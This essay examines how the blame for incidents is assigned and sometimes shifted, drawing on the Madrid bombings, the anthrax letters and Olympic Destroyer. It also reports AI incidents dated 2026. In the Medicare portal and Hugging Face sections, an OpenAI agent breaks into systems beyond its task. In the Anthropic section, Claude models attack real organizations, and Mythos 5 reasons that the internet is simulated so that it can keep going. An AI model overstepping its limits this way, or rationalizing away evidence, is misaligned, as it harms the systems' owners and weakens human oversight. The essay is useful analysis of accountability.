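A court may take years to decide who was responsible for an AI incident, and governments act long before that. Officials might gain powers in the meantime and keep them regardless of who turns out to be responsible. But blaming the wrong group early can also hurt a government politically. Spain's government blamed the Basque group ETA for the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which jihadists had carried out, and lost the general election three days after the attack.

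### How long attribution took in five cases

| Case | Event | First suspicion | Formal attribution | Attribution lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonial Pipeline | May 7, 2021 | May 10, 2021 | May 10, 2021: the FBI named the DarkSide ransomware | 3 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | July 11, 2026 | July 16, 2026: Hugging Face blamed an AI agent system it couldn't identify | July 21, 2026: OpenAI named its own models | 10 days |
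| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 (discovery) | December 18, 2020: the US secretary of state blamed Russia | April 15, 2021: the White House named the SVR | 4 months |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | July 2017: Ukraine's security service blamed Russia | February 15, 2018: the UK and the US named Russia's military | 7½ months |
| Anthrax letters | September 18, 2001 (first postmarks) | October 2001: President Bush mentioned a possible link to al-Qaeda | August 6, 2008: the Justice Department named a scientist at an Army laboratory | Almost 7 years |

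The SolarWinds spies began sending out their tainted update in about March 2020, so attribution came more than a year after the spying started.

The two fastest attributions were also the easiest, because the FBI named only a piece of software and OpenAI admitted its own involvement. The White House took months to accuse parts of the Russian government. Attribution of an AI incident could be fast or slow, depending on whether the developer recognizes its own model and admits it.

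### What takes the time

Some of the delay is technical. In the anthrax case, scientists had to develop new genetic tests before they could trace the powder. Even when officials know the culprit, they may need time to work out what they can say without exposing a source, or to persuade allies to join the accusation.

NotPetya probably involved all of this. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had concluded in November, with high confidence, that Russia's military was behind the attack. If that report is right, about three of the seven and a half months passed after the CIA had reached its conclusion. The published record doesn't show how much of that time was due to secrecy, allies or politics.

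The influence of politics on attribution was easier to see after the SolarWinds hack. The day after the secretary of state blamed Russia, President Trump suggested that China might be responsible. The Biden administration later named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, on the same day it announced sanctions and expulsions, so it may have waited to assign blame until its response was ready.

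When attribution is slow for technical reasons, nobody has an obvious advantage, because nobody knows the answer yet. But a government that already knows the culprit can choose when to say so, and so can a developer that has found its own model in the logs.

### The advantage of moving first

Suppose the port's booking records disappear and officials suspect foreign spies that same day. The president lets an intelligence agency inspect AI developers' logs, and Congress pays for 300 new staff. Four months later, investigators conclude that the agent acted on its own. By then the agency has offices, contracts and employees who can point to other dangers. Closing the program would take political effort, and few politicians would gain much by closing it.

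The 2002 authorization of force against Iraq supports the argument for a first-mover advantage, since Congress took 23 years to repeal it. CISA's recent history fits less well, because a later administration cut its staff heavily. Some of the fastest measures, such as CISA's order to disconnect SolarWinds software, also didn't require anyone to identify a culprit.

In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book of case studies, the political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) describe the period after a crisis as a framing contest. Politicians, officials and critics offer competing accounts of how bad the event was, who caused it and what should change. A crisis can make people doubt their usual understanding of the world, which can weaken the authority of anyone who relied on it.

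The cases in the book had very different outcomes. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder responded visibly to the 2002 floods in Germany and won an election weeks later. Sweden's government suffered far more than Finland's over its response to the 2004 tsunami, which killed tourists from both countries. In Belgium, public anger over the Dutroux child murders led to a police reorganization. Sweden changed little after militants seized the West German embassy in Stockholm in 1975.

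In a 2009 article, the same researchers compared 15 cases. Leaders tended to fare better if the cause seemed outside their control, if they hadn't been in office long, and if experts rather than politicians ran the inquiry. With so few cases, these are closer to hypotheses than established rules. They suggest that an early account also has to hold up when others dispute it.

Politicians' framing may also not follow events closely. MILAB's *New publication on illiberal policy frames and crisis narratives* (2025) summarizes a study of legislators in Austria, Germany, Hungary and the United States. Their use of illiberal arguments about migration and COVID-19 did not closely track the number of asylum seekers or deaths. If the same is true of AI, politicians who already see it as a foreign threat may keep saying so whether or not an incident gives them an opportunity.

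### Madrid, March 2004

On March 11, 2004, ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid and killed 192 people, as Miller (2022) recounts in *Blame games*. Spain was due to vote three days later. The interior minister said there was "no doubt" that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible, and Prime Minister José María Aznar phoned newspaper editors to tell them the same, according to The Irish Times' *How fake news about the Madrid bombings continues to divide Spanish politics* (2024). At Spain's request, the UN Security Council condemned ETA by name that day.

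ETA was a reasonable first suspect. Less than two weeks before the bombings, police had caught two of its members driving explosives toward Madrid. But within hours of the attack, police found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koranic verses. An unexploded bomb then led them to several suspects, and they arrested them the day before the election. Meanwhile, ministers kept pointing to ETA.

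Aznar's government had a political reason to blame ETA. Aznar had supported the invasion of Iraq, which most Spaniards opposed, so voters might see an Islamist attack as retaliation for his policy. Olmeda (2005), in *Fear or Falsehood?*, describes a contest between two frames, "ETA did it" and "the government is lying." The second prevailed, partly because Aznar had lost credibility. The opposition Socialists won the election.

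The false accusation may not have decided the result. Aznar's party was about five points ahead in the polls before the attack, but Time (2004) reported that leaked private polls from both main parties showed a tie hours before the bombs went off. The economist José Montalvo later used the votes of Spaniards abroad, who had voted before the attack, to estimate the result without it, and concluded that Aznar's party would have won. That is good evidence that the bombings mattered, but it can't separate anger about the accusation from anger about Iraq.

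Although the government lost office, security officials gained some power. Two weeks after the bombings, EU leaders created the post of counter-terrorism coordinator, which still existed 20 years later. In May, Spain set up a national center to coordinate counterterrorism work. Both would have been useful against ETA too, so these gains probably didn't depend on who had planted the bombs.

The wrong account also persisted after the government that promoted it left office. A Spanish court convicted 21 people in 2007 and found no evidence of ETA's involvement, but The Irish Times reports that the ETA theory was still dividing Spanish politics in 2024.

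### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal training exercise. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

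| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew about the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | OpenAI; from September 11, Services Australia, which runs Medicare; from September 15, the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 days | The prime minister's office and other agencies as well |

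Australian officials were already worried about OpenAI's agents during the first period. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defense agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face intrusion. The agency didn't know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for earlier misbehavior. Its security team waited about a month, then emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent several days confirming the flaw and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting.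 By then government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare hack while attending the UN General Assembly (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Five days later, OpenAI apologized and promised support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defenses, and an Australian task force.

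The apology also changed OpenAI's account of the incident. The company's first email had said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) quotes the company as saying the agent had retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI still had no evidence that the agent had reached medical records.

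In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Kwon now thought it was better to give a warning with partial information, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

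On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. It promised an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks. It also said it would consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government withheld the full review, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security. None of these powers exists yet, because the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

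### Did the delay help anyone?

OpenAI gained at least a month to investigate without public pressure. In September Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who later said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. But the government could then complain about the silence as well as the breach. Albanese called the breach's direct effects "minor," and the scandal might have been much smaller if OpenAI had disclosed the breach sooner.

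OpenAI seems to have avoided prosecution. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company would face no criminal penalties. There's no sign that the delay was the reason. Australian law may not apply to an agent that nobody told to hack. The American hacking law has the same problem.

The government gained a strong argument for regulation, although it was already preparing AI laws. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes ministers hardening their language before they learned of the breach. The incident probably made the plans tougher and easier to defend. Mandatory reporting follows directly from OpenAI's late reporting of the breach.

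OpenAI's lateness also drew attention away from the government's own mistakes. Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated," and nine days passed before the email's contents reached the prime minister's office. Auditors found that Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 117 of the 165 data breaches it reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Marles nonetheless said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections," a claim the public can't check without the full report.

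In hindsight, neither OpenAI nor the government had much reason to want the delay. It gave OpenAI some time but then made its position worse, and the government benefited more from being able to blame OpenAI for the delay than from the delay itself.

Australia proposed powers suited to the kind of culprit it blamed. Ministers faulted a company for carelessness and promised a regulator and possibly new criminal offences, while the Industry Department's AI Safety Institute would test models. The signals agency investigated the breach and took part in the review, but the published plans don't give it authority over AI developers.

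### When an early account lasts

An early account is more likely to last if nobody outside the government can disprove it quickly. Spanish police found contrary evidence within hours, and voters heard about it before they voted. After the reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, by contrast, the National Security Agency kept most of the intercepted messages secret for decades. A false account of an AI incident could be corrected quickly or last a long time. If officials blame a foreign hacker but the developer's logs contain evidence that its own model was responsible, the mistake could last as long as the developer stays quiet.

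It also matters whether officials pass a law or create an agency based on the account before it is corrected. Aznar's government had only three days and created nothing that depended on ETA's guilt, but a government with four months could do much more.

Officials can disconnect affected systems, fix the flaw, preserve logs and warn other likely victims before they know whether a spy, a thief or a model caused the incident. Services Australia could have passed OpenAI's email to the signals agency on the day it read the email, instead of four days later.

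Developers could likewise send a short first notice and correct it as they learn more. The Australian review recommended considering both legal protections for companies that report early and criminal penalties for companies that fail to prevent harm. The penalties could make companies' lawyers more cautious about reporting anything. The government will have to decide how far an early report protects the company that makes it.

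Emergency powers could also have an end date. If it turned out that no foreign spy had touched the port's booking records, the intelligence agency would lose its access to developers' logs on that date unless Congress voted to extend it.

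## What did the wrong suspects in the 2001 anthrax attacks leave behind?

The US government took almost seven years to name the person it blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, and in that time it spent about $40 billion on programs to protect civilians from biological attack. Officials had designed these programs mainly to defend against foreign governments and terrorists, but the FBI concluded that the attacker was an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines.

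### From al-Qaeda to an Army laboratory

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores. The first letters, postmarked September 18, went to NBC News and the New York Post, and later ones went to two Democratic senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

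The letters carried the date September 11 and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great." President Bush soon mentioned a possible link to al-Qaeda, and Senator John McCain said on television that some of the anthrax might have come from Iraq. ABC News reported that the powder contained bentonite, an additive associated with Iraq's weapons program. The White House denied this, and later tests found no bentonite. The idea that the anthrax came from Iraq was still consistent with the fear of Iraqi biological weapons that helped persuade Congress to authorize war in 2002.

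The FBI was less sure that the attacker was foreign. In November 2001 it published a profile of a lone man who might work in a laboratory. Its agents also followed al-Qaeda leads overseas but found no link to the letters.

In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest." Hatfill had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland until 1999. He had commissioned a report on sending anthrax through the mail, and he had refilled a prescription for an anthrax antibiotic two days before each mailing. But biodefense researchers often wrote such scenarios, and he took the antibiotic for a persistent sinus infection. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the batch of spores they identified as the source. Hatfill sued over leaks to the press, and in June 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million.

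By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, who kept that batch in a flask at the same institute. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing and couldn't convincingly explain why. The investigators thought he wanted to save his vaccine program, which was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. If they were right, the attacker wanted the government to spend more on biodefense, which it did after the attacks.

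Ivins had also helped with the investigation. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the FBI took contaminated evidence to the institute, where managers asked him to analyze the spores.

Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. They publicly named him as the sole attacker in August and closed the case in February 2010. Ivins never stood trial, so no defense lawyer could challenge the evidence before a jury.

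### What the genetic evidence could show

When scientists grew spores from the letters, some of the colonies looked unusual. The scientists traced the differences to mutations and developed tests for four of them. They then tested more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain of anthrax, Ames. Only eight had all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to Ivins's flask.

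This was a good lead, but it didn't prove that the spores came from the flask. The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the results were "consistent with" the flask being the source but did not rule out other sources. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's anthrax, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. Laboratories had also received imprecise instructions for preparing their samples, which made comparisons less reliable.

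Even if the flask was the original source, somebody must have grown more spores from it before filling the envelopes. The reviewers couldn't say how much skill this took, or whether it took two or three days or several months. This uncertainty weakened the case against Ivins, which rested partly on his rare expertise.

Late in their work, the reviewers also received limited information about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Some of the samples showed inconsistent traces of Ames DNA, but nobody could grow anthrax from them. The National Research Council asked for a fuller review that included the classified documents. The traces are weak evidence of a foreign source, but they are a reason not to treat the question as completely closed.

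GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the genetic tests were generally valid, but that the FBI had not measured how uncertain the results were. The FBI also didn't fully understand how the mutations arise. A match is much stronger evidence if the mutations are very rare than if they appear almost every time someone grows a large batch, because then two batches could easily match by chance. Without knowing how common the mutations are, nobody can calculate how strongly the match points to the flask.

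Neither review took a position on Ivins's guilt. Both examined the science, not his working hours, emails or behavior. Since several people had access to the flask, even a perfect match couldn't have identified the attacker. The case depends on whether investigators correctly ruled out everyone else. They may well have done so, but they had spent years pursuing Hatfill.

### What the government built in the meantime

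The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). They cover civilian programs and some military ones.

| Fiscal year | Health and Human Services | Defense | Homeland Security, with Project BioShield | All agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 324 | 734 | 40 | 1,327 |
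| 2002 | 2,980 | 1,046 | 85 | 4,970 |
| 2003 | 4,035 | 1,053 | 119 | 5,604 |
| 2004 | 3,704 | 1,246 | 1,923 | 7,206 |
| 2005 | 4,148 | 1,335 | 3,023 | 9,509 |
| 2006 | 4,090 | 1,679 | 523 | 6,722 |
| 2007 | 4,044 | 1,406 | 397 | 6,222 |
| 2008 (requested) | 4,182 | 1,690 | 340 | 6,770 |

Most of the 2001 spending came before the letters, because that fiscal year ended on September 30. Counting only civilian programs, spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005.

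The Defense Department received more than half the money in 2001. Two years later it received less than a fifth, and the health department received 72%. The weapon seems to have mattered more than the suspect in determining which institution gained most, since treating and preventing disease is the health department's job whoever spreads it. If fear of a foreign enemy had mattered most, we would expect the military to have kept its lead.

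Project BioShield paid for drugs and vaccines that companies had little other reason to develop, because the government would be almost the only buyer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for it in an appropriations act for 2004 (Sell and Watson, 2013, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*). The money first went to the new Department of Homeland Security, and Congress later authorized moving what was left to the health department. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* credits the program with adding 11 products to the national emergency stockpile.

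The Department of Homeland Security also ran BioWatch, which samples the air in large cities for dangerous microbes. It cost $85 million in 2007. States received federal money for public health laboratories, and the number of those laboratories equipped to handle microbes such as anthrax rose from 69 in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

New laws gave the health and agriculture departments more control over laboratories. A 1996 law, passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, had regulated only transfers of dangerous microbes and toxins between laboratories. When the letters arrived, officials didn't know which laboratories held anthrax. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that this made the spores harder to trace. A 2002 law required laboratories to register if they possessed or used the listed microbes and toxins. The FBI became responsible for checking the people who wanted access to them.

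### The letters, September 11 or earlier plans?

Some of this growth had begun before the anthrax letters were mailed. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (September 2001) describes federal research and preparedness programs already under way. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes preparedness spending as "already rising" before a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill became law in January 2002.

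The United States already had five sites with laboratories at the highest level of containment before the attacks, and three of them dated from the 1990s. Rhodes (2007) told Congress in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* that the later expansion was partly a response to new infectious diseases.

The health department's biodefense money grew ninefold in a single year, which earlier plans can't easily explain. September 11 might explain it, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the letters, the first of which were postmarked only a week later. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of work at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, credits both with expanding the government's research program. My guess is that September 11 made Congress willing to spend much more on terrorism, and the letters, two of which went to senators, directed more of that money toward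 disease.

The money didn't depend on blaming foreigners. Hatfill, an American, had been the best-known suspect for more than a year when Congress funded BioShield. Spending rose while public suspicion moved from al-Qaeda and Iraq to an American laboratory, and officials still had no culprit. The attack had shown that a biological weapon could kill Americans, and al-Qaeda was trying to develop one, so officials didn't need to identify the attacker to build these programs.

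### More people with access

Research on defending against a threat increases the number of people who handle it. Scientists can't test an anthrax vaccine properly without anthrax. Likewise, a government that wants to defend against AI models with strong hacking abilities has to let its testers use such models.

GAO compared the size of the program with its oversight, using records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates laboratories that hold agents dangerous to people. The laboratories counted here work at the second-highest level of containment.

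| | 2004 | 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| CDC inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| CDC oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories more than tripled, while the number of people with access grew by about a quarter. The count of people includes maintenance and computer staff as well as scientists. There is no comparable count from 2001, because laboratories didn't have to be fully registered until late 2003. The expansion probably gave more people access to dangerous microbes than had it in 2001, but we can't tell how many more.

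The new background checks were better suited to keeping out known extremists than to spotting a trusted employee who might become dangerous. The FBI searched databases for criminal convictions, terrorist connections and long involuntary stays in psychiatric hospitals. Ivins had committed burglaries, but the police never caught him and he told only his psychiatrists. The Army certified him under its own program for checking that workers were reliable in November 2007, the same month he lost access to the high-containment laboratories.

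Better record-keeping might not have stopped Ivins either. The flask originally held a liter of liquid with about 30 trillion spores. Experts told GAO that ordinary counting errors could hide the loss of 5% of them, or 1.5 trillion, enough for roughly 0.7 grams of powder at the highest concentration found in the letters. A thief could also take far fewer spores and grow more. Theft of model weights is similarly hard to detect by looking for missing material, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

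The expansion may still have been worthwhile. If Ivins was guilty, he was one attacker among several thousand scientists and technicians over about 60 years, so the risk from any one insider is very small. The same laboratories can help develop treatments for natural diseases, which kill far more people than anthrax letters. But no federal agency was responsible for weighing these benefits against the total risk, or for looking for threats from insiders.

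### What changed after 2008

Naming Ivins led officials to reconsider how they screened laboratory workers. The Army set up a task force the day after the FBI's announcement. In September 2008 CDC inspectors spent two weeks at Ivins's institute, and they believed their findings contributed to a later decision to suspend work there while staff checked its stocks. In January 2009 President Bush ordered a government-wide review of laboratory security. President Obama later ordered greater scrutiny of people with access to the riskiest microbes, as HSToday reports.

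New rules in 2012 required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to explain how they would decide who could have access and when to take it away. *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013) criticized the rules for leaving most decisions to the laboratories. The rules didn't require psychological assessments, video monitoring or a second person in the room. The accompanying guidance called the scientist the FBI had identified "the most likely perpetrator," although prosecutors had said without qualification that he did it.

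One reason for this caution was that the government's biosecurity advisory board found little evidence that screening programs could predict who would become a threat. Scientists also worried that intrusive checks would drive good researchers away, and the virologist Peter Palese told The Scientist that stricter rules wouldn't stop a "mad scientist."

Ivins's case suggests that existing powers might have been enough. He had repeatedly given the Army permission to see his psychiatric records, but the Army didn't read them. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that if the Army had done so, it would have barred him from working with anthrax long before 2001. Warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, and the panel was studying a man the government had already named as a murderer. Still, a new law alone wouldn't have fixed the Army's failure to use the permission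 it had.

The larger programs hardly changed. Sell and Watson put civilian biodefense spending, without BioShield, at $5.5 billion in 2008, $6.0 billion in 2009 and $5.6 billion in 2012. BioShield received another $2.2 billion in 2009, but Congress had set that money aside years before the FBI named Ivins. BioWatch's budget rose to about $115 million in 2013. That year Congress renewed BioShield and suggested $2.8 billion for the next five years. In 2014 GAO still found lab oversight "fragmented and self-policing," according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

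Some of this persistence had little to do with a reluctance to admit a mistake. Of the $6.69 billion proposed for 2014, 88% was for programs that also served other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for epidemics and studying infectious diseases. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes both parties' continued support for these programs. Vaccines and antibiotics would also be useful after an attack by another insider. The case for reconsidering the research laboratories was stronger, because they gave potential insiders access to dangerous microbes, but in 2009 the government was still planning, building or paying for seven more at the highest level of containment.

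## Who misplaces the blame on purpose, and how can it be detected?

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he wrote "Allah is great" in them to make Americans blame somebody else. Such an attack is usually called a false flag. Companies and governments under scrutiny seldom fake evidence, but they can shift the blame by stressing some true facts and leaving out others. That is harder to expose because an honest mistake can look the same.

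### Three ways to avoid blame

In his 2010 book *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood described three strategies officials use to avoid blame. According to Boerbaitz's review, they can change how an event looks, change who is formally responsible for it, or change how they work so that less blame reaches them. Officials could use all three in response to the port's lost booking records.

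| Strategy | Example | What an investigator could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation | The developer describes the deletion as a "synchronization error" | Whether the agent's logs fit that description |
| Delegation | The developer has a contractor run its safety tests, then blames the contractor for missing the fault | Who chose the tests, and who could have stopped the release |
| Policy design | The shipping company makes an employee approve every action, too fast to check any of them | How long each approval took, and how often the employee refused |

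In the last example, the employee becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Any of these could also have a good reason behind it. Outside testers may find faults that the developer's staff missed, and an approval step can stop a bad command. Hood argues that a reform can both protect its author from blame and improve the organization. Boerbaitz objects that this makes the theory hard to test, since nobody can easily prove why an official set up a committee or handed over a task.

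An investigator often doesn't need to establish what the company intended. If the employee approved 4,000 actions in a day and refused none, the approval step wasn't protecting the port.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic explained why Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

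This explanation suited Anthropic because a company can repair a test environment quickly, whereas a flaw in the model's behavior might affect the product it sells. Anthropic also contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's, in which the models had used an unknown software flaw to get out. Claude had found an open path, and Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

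Some evidence in the July post already did not fit the explanation well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, the correct year.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment. Its researchers had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models were given.

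| Model | July account | What the September assessment added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Believed the package site was part of the simulation | Clearer signs of a real network hardly changed its behavior; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it realized the target was real | Kept attacking in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck |
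| Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company and kept attacking | Almost never questioned whether the company was a permitted target |

The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been during the task. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had read the evidence in a way that let it continue. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

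Anthropic's July explanation looks more like a hasty judgment than a deliberate attempt to avoid blame, although the haste led to an error in the company's favor. Anthropic had started its review only a week before it published. It listed its own failures, such as not monitoring the tests live, and promised to make repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone." It later published experiments that made its model look worse.

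For a while, the wording shifted toward blaming the contractor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment." That may be accurate, but it leaves out the misunderstanding Anthropic had been part of.

Preparing for outside review helped expose an incident from January that Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to give METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's review will be a better test of the September explanation. That explanation is also useful to Anthropic, which cites the incidents as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI, a policy it already supported.

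### Three accounts of the Minab school strike

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system, which had helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored.

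Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

All three accounts could be true. Suppose a database still listed the school as a military building, the software processed that entry as designed, and an officer who trusted the system too much approved the target. Palantir would be right that its software had no fault, Amodei would be right that a person decided, and the officials would be right about the old data and the reliance on AI. But Palantir and Anthropic each answered the question on which they look best.

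We also learn little from "a human decides" about how much the human could check. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people presumably shared the work, and planners may have prepared some targets long before, so we can't infer from the average how long anybody spent on the school, though the approval records might show it.

Investigators would also need to know when someone last updated the entry for the building, what Maven recommended, and who received the warnings. The Pentagon holds most of this evidence and had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. Amodei's uncertainty is plausible, since Anthropic has told a court that it can't access a model after the Pentagon deploys it. But without access, Anthropic can't correct the military's account, as it might after an incident on its own servers.

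The answer would affect who has to change. If old data caused the strike, the military's intelligence staff have to fix how they maintain target lists. If the software ranked the school as a target despite good data, the case for outside testing of military AI becomes much stronger. If officers approved targets too quickly to check them, Congress could require more time or more reviewers.

### When blaming a rival is useful

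An accusation against a foreign rival can help the accuser's other aims. Anthropic had been arguing for tight limits on China's access to advanced chips before its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it isn't evidence that the accusation was false.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a motive should count. Suppose that, before anyone makes an accusation, there is a 50% chance that China is behind a certain type of attack. A neutral company names China in 90% of the cases where China did it and 10% of the cases where it didn't, so its accusations are right 90% of the time. A company that wants to blame China names it in 95% of the cases where China did it and 40% of the cases where it didn't. Its accusations are right about 70% of the time,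 so they are weaker evidence but still useful.

If the victims' own records also point to China, those records are just as convincing whichever company made the accusation. An honest accuser with an obvious motive therefore gains the most from publishing evidence that others can check.

An accuser's motive can also mislead readers even when every accusation is true. A company that looks hardest for Chinese hackers will probably find more of them, and readers may then overestimate China's share of all attacks. Readers can partly correct for this by checking what else the company reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers eight months of cases and includes fraud and influence operations as well as hacking.

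### The forged clues at the 2018 Olympics

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The official website went offline, so people couldn't print their tickets, and reporters at the opening ceremony lost WiFi. Within days, researchers had found features in the malware that they associated with hackers from North Korea, China and Russia, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center.

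Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, concluded that the malware alone couldn't identify the culprit. Part of it erased files in the same unusual way as malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But other researchers had already published a description of the Lazarus malware, so anyone could have copied it. The program also shared code with a tool that Chinese hackers had used, but that tool came from free software.

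The strongest clue against North Korea was a technical fingerprint in the file that matched Lazarus perfectly. But when Kaspersky researchers visited one of the affected sites in South Korea, the attackers' apparent motives and methods didn't fit Lazarus. The researchers then checked the fingerprint against the rest of the program and found that the two didn't match. They concluded on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, that somebody had deliberately copied the fingerprint from North Korean malware.

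Kaspersky is a Russian company, and its finding cleared a suspect whose guilt would have been convenient for Russia. Dismissing the research because of its origin would have been a mistake. Other researchers could check the finding because they had copies of the same file.

Exposing the forgery did not reveal who was behind it. In October 2020, two years and eight months after the Olympics attack, the UK government (2020) said that Russia's GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. A US indictment covered both that attack and NotPetya (US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020)). Daily Sabah (2020) reported that Moscow had repeatedly denied such accusations.

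Talos pointed out in 2018 that wrong accusations by outsiders help the guilty, because a government can quote them when it denies responsibility. Researchers who named North Korea too early may have given the GRU such accusations to quote.

### Hacking the hackers

Another Russian-linked group, Turla, broke into the systems of Iranian hackers, took their tools, and used their infrastructure to spy on other victims, mostly in the Middle East. The NSA (2019) judged that the Iranians were almost certainly unaware of this. Examining a single file revealed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer, but it would not have done so here because the tools really were Iranian.

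Investigators worked it out by comparing many victims. On some networks, a computer linked to Iran had installed the spying software, and then a computer linked to Turla had started using it. Turla had also searched the internet for hidden entrances that the Iranians had made. The Iranians would have known where these were, so the search suggested that someone else was involved.

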